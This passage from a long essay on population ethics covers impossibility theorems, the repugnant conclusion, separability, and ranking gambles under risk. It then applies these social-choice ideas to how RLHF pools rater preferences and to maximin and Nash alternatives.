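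| Population-adjusted maximin, κₙ = 2 − 1/n | 190 | 1.95 | Dominance Addition |

Critical-level leximin compares the ten newcomers at 1 with ten imaginary people at 0, and then compares 101 with 100, so it ranks the larger population as better. It also satisfies Inequality Aversion in the most extreme way, since a single person at the low level is enough. The only condition left for it to violate is Quality.

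Truncated leximin compares the ten newcomers with the original ten at 100 and ranks the addition as worse. Under rank-discounting, the newcomers occupy the ranks with the most weight, and the original ten keep about a thousandth of their former weight. Population-adjusted maximin depends only on the lowest level, which falls from 100 to 1. This rule had no failures in the last table, but it ranks as worse a change that benefits everyone who would exist anyway and creates nobody with a bad life.

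Total egalitarianism does worst here, because it gives up two conditions when the theorem requires only one.

### Giving up Inequality Aversion or transitivity

None of the rules in the table violates Inequality Aversion, but Thomas's thesis describes one that does. *Total lexic utilitarianism* measures each life by two numbers, which he nicknames love and money. It adds up each quantity over the population and compares love first, so any amount of love outweighs any amount of money. An excellent life contains some love and a barely good life contains none, so no number of barely good lives outranks one excellent life. The rule also satisfies Dominance Addition and Egalitarian Dominance. It violates Inequality Aversion because no amount of extra money for other people makes up for taking away ten people's love.

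Thomas argues that giving up Inequality Aversion is no great loss. Ordinary and lexic total utilitarianism both ignore how well off a beneficiary already is, yet only the ordinary version satisfies Inequality Aversion, so the condition is a poor test of concern for equality. It requires that tiny benefits to enough people can make up for the loss of all real joy in the world. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion would probably reject that too.

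Huemer's objection about Mozart applies here too, because there must be some step down from excellent to barely good lives at which no number of the worse lives can make up for the drop in quality. Thomas replies that finitely many small steps may not connect the two kinds of life, but he does not defend the lexic rule. Its natural extension to gambles ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of an excellent population, with a barely good one otherwise, above a guaranteed barely good population ten times as large. Thomas finds such results hard to believe.

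Others, including Temkin, have considered giving up the transitivity of "better than". Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded Parfit's argument in a computer proof assistant and found that a less drastic option is to weaken transitivity to acyclicity, which rules out only cycles in which each option is strictly better than the next. This removes the contradiction if adding the worse-off people merely fails to make things worse. But when the original ten rise to 101 and the newcomers have good lives, the change looks like a strict improvement. Then ten at 100 are better than twenty at 60, which are better than the unequal population, which is better than ten at 100, and acyclicity forbids this cycle.

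### Replacing Dominance Addition

Someone who likes truncated leximin may not mind losing Dominance Addition. But Arrhenius has a theorem that does without it. It keeps Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion and adds three conditions, each of which has to hold whoever else exists:

- *Quality Addition.* For some group of people with excellent lives, adding that group is at least as good as adding any number of people with lives barely worth living.
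- *Non-Sadism.* Adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad ones.
- *Non-Extreme Priority.* Lifting one person from just below neutrality to just above it does not justify lowering some sufficiently large number of people from excellent lives to barely good ones.

Let p be the size of the group in Quality Addition, and q the number of people in Non-Extreme Priority.

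1. By Non-Extreme Priority, p + q people at 100 and one at −1 are at least as good as p at 100 and q + 1 at 3.
2. By Quality Addition, those are at least as good as p + q + r people at 3, for any r.
3. By Egalitarian Dominance, those are better than p + q + r people at 2.
4. By Inequality Aversion, if r is large enough, those are at least as good as p + q at 100 and r at 1.
5. By Non-Sadism, those are at least as good as p + q at 100 and one at −1, which is where we started.

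Together, these intuitions imply that some population is better than itself, so no rule can satisfy them all. Truncated leximin violates Non-Extreme Priority because it counts lowering any number of people from welfare 100 to 3 as an improvement if doing so raises one person from −1 to 3. Rank-discounted, critical-level and average utilitarianism violate Non-Sadism.

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, points out that a version of the mere addition argument leads to the very repugnant conclusion, so accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't settle the matter. Thomas's reconstruction of that proof replaces Inequality Aversion with two conditions on trading one person's small gain or loss against the welfare of many others. Total utilitarianism satisfies both conditions and implies the very repugnant conclusion.

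### How much a rule can avoid

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any ranking meeting three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Sakamoto revisits such results using the standard axioms of population economics. His geometric-mean rule satisfies those axioms, including a version of continuity that also covers comparisons between populations of different sizes, and still avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion.

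The rule from the last section also gives up Dominance Addition, so it does not refute the second theorem. Under the simple version of the rule, ten people at 100 have a value of about 101, while ten at 101 together with ten at 1 have a value of about 11.

Sakamoto also proves that a rule like this must have a particular drawback. Suppose that for any population of good lives, some improvement to those lives would make up for adding one person at level 0. Say that raising ten people from 100 to 200 would be enough.

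A continuous rule that avoids the sadistic conclusion must treat adding one person at 0, the neutral level, as equally good as adding many people at 0. To avoid the sadistic conclusion, the rule must rank adding one person just above 0 at least as high as adding many just below it, and adding many just above 0 at least as high as adding one just below it. By continuity, the two additions become equally good as the levels approach 0. So ten people at 200 and 199,990 people at 0 are at least as good as ten people at 100. This leads to the repugnant conclusion, because sharing the total welfare of 2,000 equally gives 200,000 people at 0.01, and with more people at 0 the shared level would be even lower.

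Sakamoto's rule avoids this problem because the geometric mean stays at 0 once anyone has a neutral life, with welfare 0, however much everyone else gains. A single such life can therefore ruin what he calls a "galactic utopia".

Sakamoto could have given up continuity instead. He describes a rule that first compares how bad the bad lives are and considers good lives only to break ties. Under that rule, one person slightly below neutrality outweighs any gain to any number of happy people. He calls both results normatively implausible, which seems right.

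Even these rules fail under slightly stronger requirements. Sakamoto's *weak sadistic conclusion* is that adding the worse of two groups can be better than adding the better one. He proves that a continuous rule must imply either this or the weak repugnant conclusion if it satisfies Pareto, never ranks an unequal distribution above an equal one with the same total, and has a critical level for at least one population. A discontinuous version of leximin, which fills the smaller population with copies of its best-off member, avoids both but implies the reverse repugnant conclusion.

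### Repugnant choices beside unaffected people

Spears and Budolfson argue that avoiding the repugnant conclusion is no real achievement, because the conclusion is usually defined only for cases in which nobody exists outside the populations being compared. Every actual choice leaves some people unaffected, if only the dead. The economist Partha Dasgupta calls choices with no unaffected people "Genesis problems" and dismisses them because humans never face them.

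One example for average utilitarianism starts with ten unaffected people at welfare level −10. We can add either ten people at level 9 or 10,000 people at level 0.000001.

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten people at 9 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Add 10,000 people at 0.000001 | −99.99 | about −0.01 |

Average utilitarianism favors the 10,000 barely good lives, because they dilute the misery of the original ten. Total utilitarianism favors the ten good ones.

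Average utilitarianism can favor adding many barely good lives over a few excellent ones even when nobody has a bad life. Suppose a million unaffected people have a welfare level of 0.005. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about 0.006, while adding ten million at 0.01 raises it to about 0.0095. Spears and Budolfson prove that the same problem arises for a large class of rules, including Ng's and Hurka's compromises between the total and the average. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), such rules can even favor adding bad lives over good ones if the unaffected population is large and its average welfare is negative. For example, with a million unaffected people at −10, average utilitarianism ranks adding a million people at −1 above adding ten at 100.

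Rank-discounting has a different fault, which is that it can favour adding one barely good life over adding two much better ones. With β at ½ and one unaffected person at 1,000, adding one person at 0.01 gives a value of about 250, while adding two people at 100 gives 200. The first option scores higher because it moves the person at 1,000 up one rank instead of two, and each rank halves the weight on that person's welfare.

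The very repugnant conclusion must be extended further to cover leximin and maximin. Spears and Budolfson treat raising an existing person's welfare by a tiny amount as equivalent to adding a person at a tiny positive level. Their *extended very repugnant conclusion* is that enough of these tiny changes, together with many terrible lives, can be better than many excellent lives. Suppose one person has a welfare of −100.01 and ten others could have 100. Under leximin, it is better for those ten to have −100 if this raises the one person to −100. Rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = ½ gives the same ranking if fifteen people get the tiny benefit.

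For average utilitarianism, this is still mostly Parfit's objection. We give up excellent lives for a huge number of barely good ones, and it is difficult to see why the presence of ten strangers should make that acceptable. Sakamoto replies that the version with unaffected people isn't necessarily counterintuitive, and an average utilitarian could say that the aim is to dilute misery. But that reply doesn't help when everyone is above neutrality.

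The leximin example raises a different objection. Both options contain eleven people, and no large number of small goods outweighs anything. It seems wrong that ten people's enormous losses count for nothing against one person's tiny gain, which is the tyranny of non-aggregation. Spears and Budolfson acknowledge that they build on that dilemma. A definition broad enough to cover both objections will apply to nearly any rule. By their own account, it applies to a rule that ranks populations by the sum of their two lowest levels, and to others that ignore people at certain arbitrarily chosen ranks.

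They conclude that repugnance can't help us choose between rules, since every rule implies some instance of it. This conclusion is too strong, because a fault that appears only in some circumstances may still be less serious than one that appears in all of them. If the ten unaffected people were at 10 instead of −10, average utilitarianism would favor adding the ten people at 9, because the average would be 9.5, compared with about 0.01 if the barely good lives were added instead. Total utilitarianism makes the repugnant choice whoever else exists, provided the number of barely good lives is large enough.

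### The 2021 statement and its critics

Spears and Budolfson were among the twenty-nine signatories of the 2021 statement by Zuber and colleagues that a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be minimally adequate. Asheim and Zuber, who had developed rank-discounting to avoid the repugnant conclusion, also signed it. The signatories also thought that the conclusion "now receives too much focus" and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal.

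Some readers objected more to the statement's form than to its content. In the online discussion under *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), one commenter agreed with every claim but compared the paper to a petition and asked whether thirty equally prominent people should now publish the opposite view. Another saw some social pressure in it. A third thought the field had stagnated but complained that the statement offered no better way to do the work. Spears replied that joint statements are common in other disciplines and that this one takes a substantive position.

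The theorems give the statement some support that doesn't depend on who signed it. If no rule can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions, we can't require a rule to satisfy every one. But the same argument applies equally to Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion, so the theorems give no reason to single out Quality as the condition to drop.

### What people judge

Most of these arguments rest on what philosophers find intuitive. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. Their preference for higher total welfare grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

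Because they cared about average welfare, they judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average, as when a person at −9 joins ten people at −10. Average utilitarianism implies this, but total utilitarianism and both versions of leximin reject it.

Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, but they called a population good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones. When asked whether to press a button that would create a new world, they required roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*.

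Caviola and colleagues also review earlier surveys. In one by Spears, nearly 75% of participants thought a possible child's happiness and suffering would both be relevant to a couple's decision to have it, while 15% thought only the suffering would be. In another survey, 46% ranked a larger population of excellent lives above a smaller one. Total utilitarianism and critical-level leximin with c at 0 both require that ranking, so fewer than half of the participants agreed with these rules, even though every life was excellent.

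In a study by Starmans and Bloom, the vast majority of participants preferred one person at happiness level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. The study may not test the repugnant conclusion directly, because level 1 meant "very sad" and many participants may have been comparing a good life with fifteen bad ones.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to evaluate the work by Caviola and colleagues. Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the finding about creating people, because he expects such judgments to depend on which other populations one could choose. If he is right, this dependence also matters for the mere addition argument. Someone may see nothing wrong with adding ten people at level 1 when the only alternative is that they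 never exist, but object when all twenty people could have been at 60.

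## Whether unaffected people matter, and how the rules handle risk

A couple deciding whether to have a third child do not usually consider how many people lived in the Bronze Age or how happy they were. The couple's choice can't change those lives, so it seems safe to ignore them. A ranking of populations is *separable* if it always allows this. That is, if each person in group Z has the same level of wellbeing under both options, then population X together with Z is better than population Y together with Z exactly when X alone is better than Y alone.

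Total utilitarian, prioritarian and critical-level rules are separable because Z adds the same amount to both sums. Critical-level leximin is also separable, because inserting a person at level 7 into two sorted lists never changes which list is higher at the first place where they differ.

Average, total egalitarian and rank-discounted rules are not separable. Suppose Ann and Bob can have welfare levels of either (4, 4) or (1, 9), and the choice does not affect Cat. Take an egalitarian rule that scores an outcome for three people as total welfare minus a sixth of the sum of the gaps between each pair.

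| Cat's level | Value if Ann and Bob have (4, 4) | Value if they have (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 15.3 | 16.3 |

Which option is better for Ann and Bob depends on Cat, who has nothing at stake. An egalitarian can reply that it should, because equality is a relation between people, so nobody can tell how equal an outcome is by looking at Ann and Bob alone. If Cat is at 4, (4, 4) makes everyone equal, but if she is at 9, it leaves Ann and Bob worse off than her.

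The reply is less convincing if Cat died four thousand years ago. Independence of the Utilities of the Dead, one of the axioms behind critical-level leximin, requires us to ignore her level in that case. Anonymity extends this seemingly modest requirement to the living, because a ranking that ignores who has which level must treat an unaffected person's level of 9 the same whether that person is alive or dead. So anyone who accepts anonymity and thinks the welfare of the dead is irrelevant must ignore the welfare of every unaffected person.

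The axiom still allows the number of dead people to matter. For example, a rule could subtract a crowding penalty that grows with the square of the number of people who ever live, so that each extra person adds more to the penalty if many people came before. Excluding such rules requires a stronger condition, *existence independence*, under which it makes no difference whether the unaffected people ever existed.

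Asheim and Zuber accept that rank-discounting violates this condition and that this makes the rule harder to use. A planner has to include the dead to keep her rankings consistent over time. She also has to predict the population policies of the far future, because later generations will affect the ranks of people born today.

### The Egyptology objection

Suppose a child would live at welfare level 50, and the average for everyone else who ever lives is 49. Under average utilitarianism, the child's birth would make the world better. Archaeologists then discover that the ancient Egyptians lived far better than anyone had thought, and the estimated average rises to 51. By the same rule, the birth would now make the world worse, although nothing about the child or the family has changed. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

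The philosopher Kalle Grill has proposed avoiding the objection by averaging welfare within each generation and adding up the averages, so that the Egyptians no longer affect whether a birth today is good. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that being born around the same time does not by itself make one life relevant to another. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians of her time, who lived across an ocean nobody could cross. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when the cicadas hatch, because their child would do less to raise that generation's average.

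Grill's rule can also approve a change that harms everybody. If two people at 21 and 31 are born in one period and a third person at 11 in the next, the period averages are 26 and 11, for a total of 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone is 1 lower, the averages are 30 and 15, for a total of 45. This seems decisive against the rule, since neither total nor average utilitarianism could rank the second outcome higher.

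Tarsney and colleagues do not think the Egyptology objection works against every rule that violates separability. An egalitarian could count inequality only between people who have some significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. Whether to have a child might then depend on the welfare of the child's future neighbors but not on that of the Egyptians, which is much easier to believe.

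However, it is a different kind of egalitarianism from the rules in the earlier sections, which compare everyone who ever lives. In Parfit's Divided World, the two halves of humanity have no relationship, so under this view the inequality between them would not count. An egalitarian who answers the objection this way gives up the judgment that was supposed to show that inequality is bad in itself.

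### What happens when the unaffected population is large

A different response is that unaffected people may matter in principle, but their presence makes rules that violate separability behave like separable ones in practice. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas prove results of this kind in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They say that one rule *converges* with another, for background populations of a given type, if whenever the second rule ranks a population X above a population Y, the first ranks X plus any large enough background of that type above Y plus the same background.

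Average utilitarianism converges with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level at the background's average. If N unaffected people have an average of c, adding k people changes the average by

(total welfare of the k people − k × c) / (N + k)

The numerator is the value that critical-level utilitarianism gives to the newcomers. When N is large, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the option with the largest numerator ranks highest. For example, suppose the background average is 5 and we can add either ten people at 7 or one person at 15. Under critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 5, these additions are worth 20 and 10.

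| Unaffected people, averaging 5 | Average after adding ten at 7 | Average after adding one at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| 100 | 5.18 | 5.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.00002 | 5.00001 |

With more than eight unaffected people, the two rules agree. This does not answer the Egyptology objection, because the critical level still depends on the strangers' average. If that average were 9, the ten people would count for −20 and the one person for 6, so adding the one person would be better however many strangers there were.

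Many egalitarian rules converge with prioritarian ones in the same way. Under total egalitarianism with Gini weights, the value of a gain for Ann depends on her rank. In a huge population, adding or moving a few people hardly changes the share of people above her, so the weight on her gain depends only on her own level, as it does for a prioritarian. In the limit, this weight is twice the share of the background population better off than she is.

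If the background population consists of many copies of (9, 49), the population that Cat might have joined in the earlier example, we can use Tarsney and Thomas's theorem to work out how much an extra person at level w adds, up to a positive factor.

| Rule | Value of an extra person | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | w − 29 | 29 |
| Average egalitarianism, square roots | √w − 5 | 25 |
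| Total egalitarianism, square roots | 10√w − 25 | 6.25 |
| Total egalitarianism, Gini weights | w − 10, for w between 9 and 49 | 10 |

The theorem covers rules that subtract a penalty for inequality, if the penalty changes smoothly with the shares of people at each welfare level and is either proportional to population size or independent of it. The theorem does not cover a penalty based on the sum of all welfare gaps between people, which fits Temkin's complaints. That sum grows with the square of the population, so in a large enough world an extra person's gaps with strangers would outweigh anything good in their own life.

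Rank-discounted utilitarianism converges instead with critical-level leximin, with the critical level at the highest welfare level in the background. This happens quickly if β is ½. With only ten unaffected people at 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas also derive what they call the *Snobbish Conclusion*, that adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. A rule whose weights level off above zero, instead of shrinking towards it, converges with total utilitarianism as long as none of the affected people are worse off than everyone in the background. So the rule that was meant to lie between total utilitarianism and leximin ends up at one extreme or the other, depending on its weights at ranks too high for anyone to have intuitions about.

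### How large the real background is

The number of unaffected people needed for convergence depends on the options. It was eight in the example above, and no single formula gives it for Hurka's compromises between total and average utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion alive at any time and a death rate of 10% a year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Even if each animal is weighted by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total for mammals is about 10¹³, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ living humans.

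That is probably enough for a tax reform or a child allowance, but it may not be for choices that affect humanity's long-term survival. If the present human population lasted until the Earth became uninhabitable, another 10¹⁷ people would live, and Nick Bostrom has estimated that a civilization of digital minds spread across space could contain 10⁵² lives. A background larger than that would require many civilizations beyond our reach, and nobody knows whether any exist.

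The background population's average welfare is even less certain. If most of that population is small animals that die young, the average is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative. Average utilitarianism would then rank most options almost exactly as total utilitarianism does, and would also imply the repugnant conclusion.

An average utilitarian could ignore anyone whom present choices cannot affect. But then people at different times pursue different goals, even if they share the theory. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, a planner first creates either one person at 0, who will die before the next decision, or one person at −1, who will live on. A later planner then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

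If the person at 0 has already died, the later planner creates the one at 6, because 6 is more than 5. If the person at −1 is alive, he creates the three at 5, because an average of 3.5 is better than 2.5. The earlier planner counts everybody, so she expects an average of 3 if she creates the person at 0 and 3.5 if she creates the person at −1. She therefore creates the person at −1, even though the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 would have been better by both planners' standards.

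### Equal prospects or equal results

So far, the planner has known what each option would lead to. Under risk, a planner using a rule that gives priority to the worst off or penalizes inequality must also decide what to apply the rule to. Suppose Ann and Bob can either both have a welfare of 4.5 for certain, or face a fair coin toss that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. The planner can calculate each person's expected welfare and apply the rule to those figures, or apply the rule to each possible result and take the expected value.

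| | Prospects: toss | Prospects: certain 4.5 | Results: toss | Results: certain 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Lowest level | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, square roots | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, Gini weights | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Total utilitarianism ranks the toss higher whether it is applied to prospects or to results, because the sum of two people's expected welfare equals the expected value of their total welfare. Leximin and the egalitarian rules rank the toss higher if they are applied to prospects, but rank the certain 4.5 higher if they are applied to results.

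A planner who looks at prospects chooses an option that she is certain to regret. Whichever way the coin lands, one person has 9 and the other has 1, and her own rule ranks (4.5, 4.5) above that outcome. If she could still switch after the toss, she would want to, and then Ann and Bob would never have had the chance that made the toss attractive.

A planner who looks at results overrides everybody's interests, at least if expected welfare measures how good a prospect is for a person. This problem is much worse in big populations. Suppose a vaccine would raise the welfare of each of 100 million people from 50 to 60, except that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending up at 40. Everyone's expected welfare rises by almost 10. But about a hundred people will end up at 40, so leximin applied to results rejects the vaccine.

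Someone who judges by results can say that this unanimity depends on ignorance, since the hundred losers would object if they knew who they were. This is a reasonable point about Ann and Bob, where half the people lose badly, but a weak reason to withhold the vaccine. The same argument would rule out ambulances, because they occasionally hit people.

The results approach still allows some risks. If the coin instead put Ann and Bob both at 9 or both at 1, the expected lowest level would be 5, so the toss would be better than giving each of them 4.5 for certain. Critics of Harsanyi's theorem can therefore keep ex-ante Pareto for risks that people share equally and reject it only where a gamble creates winners and losers.

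A rule can also avoid the conflict by building caution into what is good for each person. If the worse half of an even gamble counts for ¾ in Ann's own interests, as with Gini weights, a toss between 9 and 1 is worth only 3 to her, so she too is better off with 4.5. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that many judgments that look egalitarian may really express this kind of attitude to individual risk. Rules built this way can rank outcomes exactly as an egalitarian does, but they rank a gamble the same whether Ann and Bob win together or one wins at the other's expense.

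These rules can also rank one gamble below another even though none of its results is worse. Suppose we toss a fair coin. On tails both people get 9 whatever we do, and on heads we can choose between (3.1, 3.1) and (1, 9). With Gini weights, (3.1, 3.1) is the better result. But if we treat the four equally likely positions as one prospect, the weights are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the gamble with (3.1, 3.1) scores about 4.6, while the one with (1, 9) scores 5.5. McCarthy and colleagues show that many popular theories of individual risk lead to violations like this one.

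### When a tiny chance decides everything

Leximin's absolute priority becomes more extreme under risk. In a population of a million, leximin ranks everyone at 10 above one person at 9 and the rest at 100. The premises of McCarthy and colleagues' theorem turn this into a conclusion about small probabilities:

1. By Two-Stage Anonymity, choosing the unlucky person by lot makes the second option neither better nor worse.
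2. Each person now has a one-in-a-million chance of 9 and otherwise gets 100. By Anteriority, only these prospects matter, so a single draw that puts everyone at 9 with that probability, and otherwise puts everyone at 100, is equally good.
3. A certain 10 for everyone is therefore better than this draw. By Reduction to Prospects, the draw cannot be at least as good for each person, so if the two are comparable, each is better off with the certain 10.

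With a trillion people, the same argument applies to a chance of one in a trillion. Hardly anyone lives like this, since people cross busy streets for much smaller benefits.

A supporter of leximin can reject these premises and rank gambles by the expected lowest level, using the expected second-lowest level to break ties, and so on. The gamble then beats the certain 10, because its expected lowest level is almost 100. But suppose one person is at 10 and a billion others are at 11. A policy would raise the billion to 100 but have a one-in-a-trillion chance of lowering the first person to 9. The policy lowers the expected lowest level by a trillionth of a unit, so this rule ranks it as worse, however much the billion people gain. The rule also requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses at the bottom, which leximin was supposed to avoid.

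Total utilitarianism has the opposite problem, because the total has no upper limit. However small the chance of a good outcome, its expected welfare exceeds any given certain benefit if the population is large enough. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* cites Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives. If that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would still add 10³⁰ expected lives, far more than the number of people alive today. Critical-level and prioritarian rules have the same implication if the lives are good enough. A tiny chance of vast numbers of terrible lives can likewise outweigh a certain benefit.

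Whether average utilitarianism avoids this depends on the unaffected population. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, 10¹⁰ living people have an average welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people with an average welfare of 2 will exist unless a catastrophe occurs, which has a probability of one half. The unaffected population has an average welfare of 0. Their figures imply that average utilitarianism would accept, at most, the following welfare losses per living person to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion.

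| Rule | Unaffected population | Acceptable loss per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 0.000000002 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Total utilitarianism | Any | 0.02 |

One way to repair total utilitarianism is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose a population with a positive total T has the value T / (1,000 + T), which never reaches 1. Guaranteed outcomes keep their ranking, since a higher total still has a higher value. If the total starts at zero, a guaranteed total of 100 has a value of 1/11. A gamble that yields nothing if it fails can't beat this if its chance of success is below 1/11, however large the prize.

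However, this brings back the Egyptology objection. Suppose we can either add 100 units of welfare for certain or take an even chance of adding 210. The certain gain is better if the total welfare of unaffected people is below 1,100, and the gamble is better if it is above. Small probabilities also regain their influence as this total grows, so the ceiling gives almost no protection if past people had a vast total of welfare. When the total for unaffected people is one million, a chance of about one in 10,000 of a large enough gain can be better than the certain 100.

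Another repair, which would also help leximin, is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. But small risks add up. If a society takes a billion separate risks of one in two billion each, the chance that at least one of them ends in disaster is about 39%. Someone who applies the threshold to each risk separately will ignore all of them. To avoid this, she would have to apply it to whole policies or lifetimes of choices, and the answer would then depend on how she groups the risks.

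## How AI systems weigh the welfare of existing people

AI systems already trade some people's interests off against others', both in how developers train them and in the tasks that users give them. In most of these cases the same people exist whatever the system does, so the trade-offs depend on how gains to some people count against losses to others, not on the value of an extra person.

### One reward for everybody

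Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a number, its reward, that predicts which one raters will choose. In the standard formula, if raters choose response A over response B with probability p, then

reward of A − reward of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards without straying too far from its earlier behavior.

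This formula assumes that all raters share one set of rewards. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when they don't, the reward model learns an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Pooling the ratings is therefore a way of trading off people's preferences against each other, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

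Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer long answers and choose them 65% of the time, while the other 20% strongly prefer short ones and choose them 95% of the time. Overall, raters choose the long answer 53% of the time, so a single reward model trained on their pooled choices gives it the higher reward. Separate reward models for each group would score the long answer 0.62 higher for each person in the large group and the short answer 2.94 higher for each person in the small one. For 100 raters, these differences add up to about 50 in favor of long answers and 59 in favor of short ones. So even if we treat rewards as welfare, pooling doesn't maximize total welfare. It understates strong preferences because a group's choice rate can't exceed 100%, however strong its preference.

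With more than two responses, pooling works like the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this in 2023, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates it with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins seven of the pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so training favors red, although three of the five people like blue best. If nobody had asked about green, blue would have won three to two. The ranking of red and blue thus depends on whether green is included, which violates the independence condition that total utilitarianism and leximin both satisfy.

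*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging preferences can dilute what a large group strongly wants and also smooth away rare preferences that matter a great deal to the few who have them. Raters who understand the rule could also exploit it by choosing which comparisons to supply.

How much welfare this costs depends on how closely raters' choices follow their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the best option's average utility is at most

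(β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

times that of the Borda winner, where a higher β means that raters choose the option they prefer more reliably. The limit is about 1.2 if β is 1 and about 25 if β is 10. It may seem odd that reliable raters make the guarantee worse. But if choices are noisy, how often someone picks an option is a clue to how much they care, whereas near-certain choices reveal little more than their order of preference.

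### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues tested training on pooled feedback about movie reviews, where a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The resulting model wrote very positive reviews and ignored the preference for concision. They also proved a lower limit on the mismatch between the pooled reward and each group's own reward. If two groups are equally distinctive and one supplies 10% of the feedback while the other supplies 90%, the limit is nine times as large for the smaller group.

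Chakraborty and colleagues' alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, uses a separate reward model for each group. An algorithm alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and fitting each group's model. The developer then trains a single chatbot to make the lowest of the groups' expected rewards as high as possible. This is maximin applied to groups, though they call it egalitarian. It does not protect someone whose tastes differ from their group's.

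*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares maximin with a utilitarian objective, which adds up the parties' rewards, and a *Nash* objective, which multiplies them. It assumes the developer knows which party gave each piece of feedback. In the paper's example, half the population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. All three options have the same sum, and pooled comparisons don't distinguish them either, so A or C may be selected by chance, leaving half the population with a reward of 0. The Nash and maximin objectives both select the compromise, B.

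With other numbers, the three objectives each favor a different option:

| Rewards for two parties | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | **1.1** | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 | **0.18** | 0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.16 | **0.4** |

When rewards are positive, ranking by their product is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms, so the Nash objective is a prioritarian rule.

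*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can maximize a weighted sum of utilities while limiting how much any person or group may lose compared with a system that chooses at random. Maximin is the special case with the strictest possible limit. A looser limit resembles the principle that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose, which was to maximize the average subject to a minimum.

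### Why rewards are not welfare levels

All these objectives apply the formulas for ranking populations to rewards, which represent only what raters prefer. The arguments for total utilitarianism and leximin, however, concern how well people's lives go. A movie fan who wants shorter reviews may be well off, so protecting the group with the lowest reward does not necessarily protect the worst off.

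Maximin also requires comparing reward levels between groups, but raters' choices don't determine those levels. The standard formula predicts raters' choices only from differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged.

- If each group's less-liked answer has a reward of 0, the groups' expected rewards are 0.62 × (1 − q) and 2.94 × q. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, which makes q about 17%.
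- If each group's favorite has a reward of 0 instead, the expected rewards are −0.62 × q and −2.94 × (1 − q), and q is about 83%.

The two versions fit the raters' choices equally well, yet maximin gives nearly opposite instructions. The Nash objective has the same weakness.

Ranking options by the sum of rewards does not depend on where each group's zero is, but it requires the units to be comparable. A unit of reward measures how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much is at stake for them. Someone who always picks the answer with fewer commas has a larger difference in reward between the two answers than someone who usually, but not always, recognizes the advice that would protect their health.

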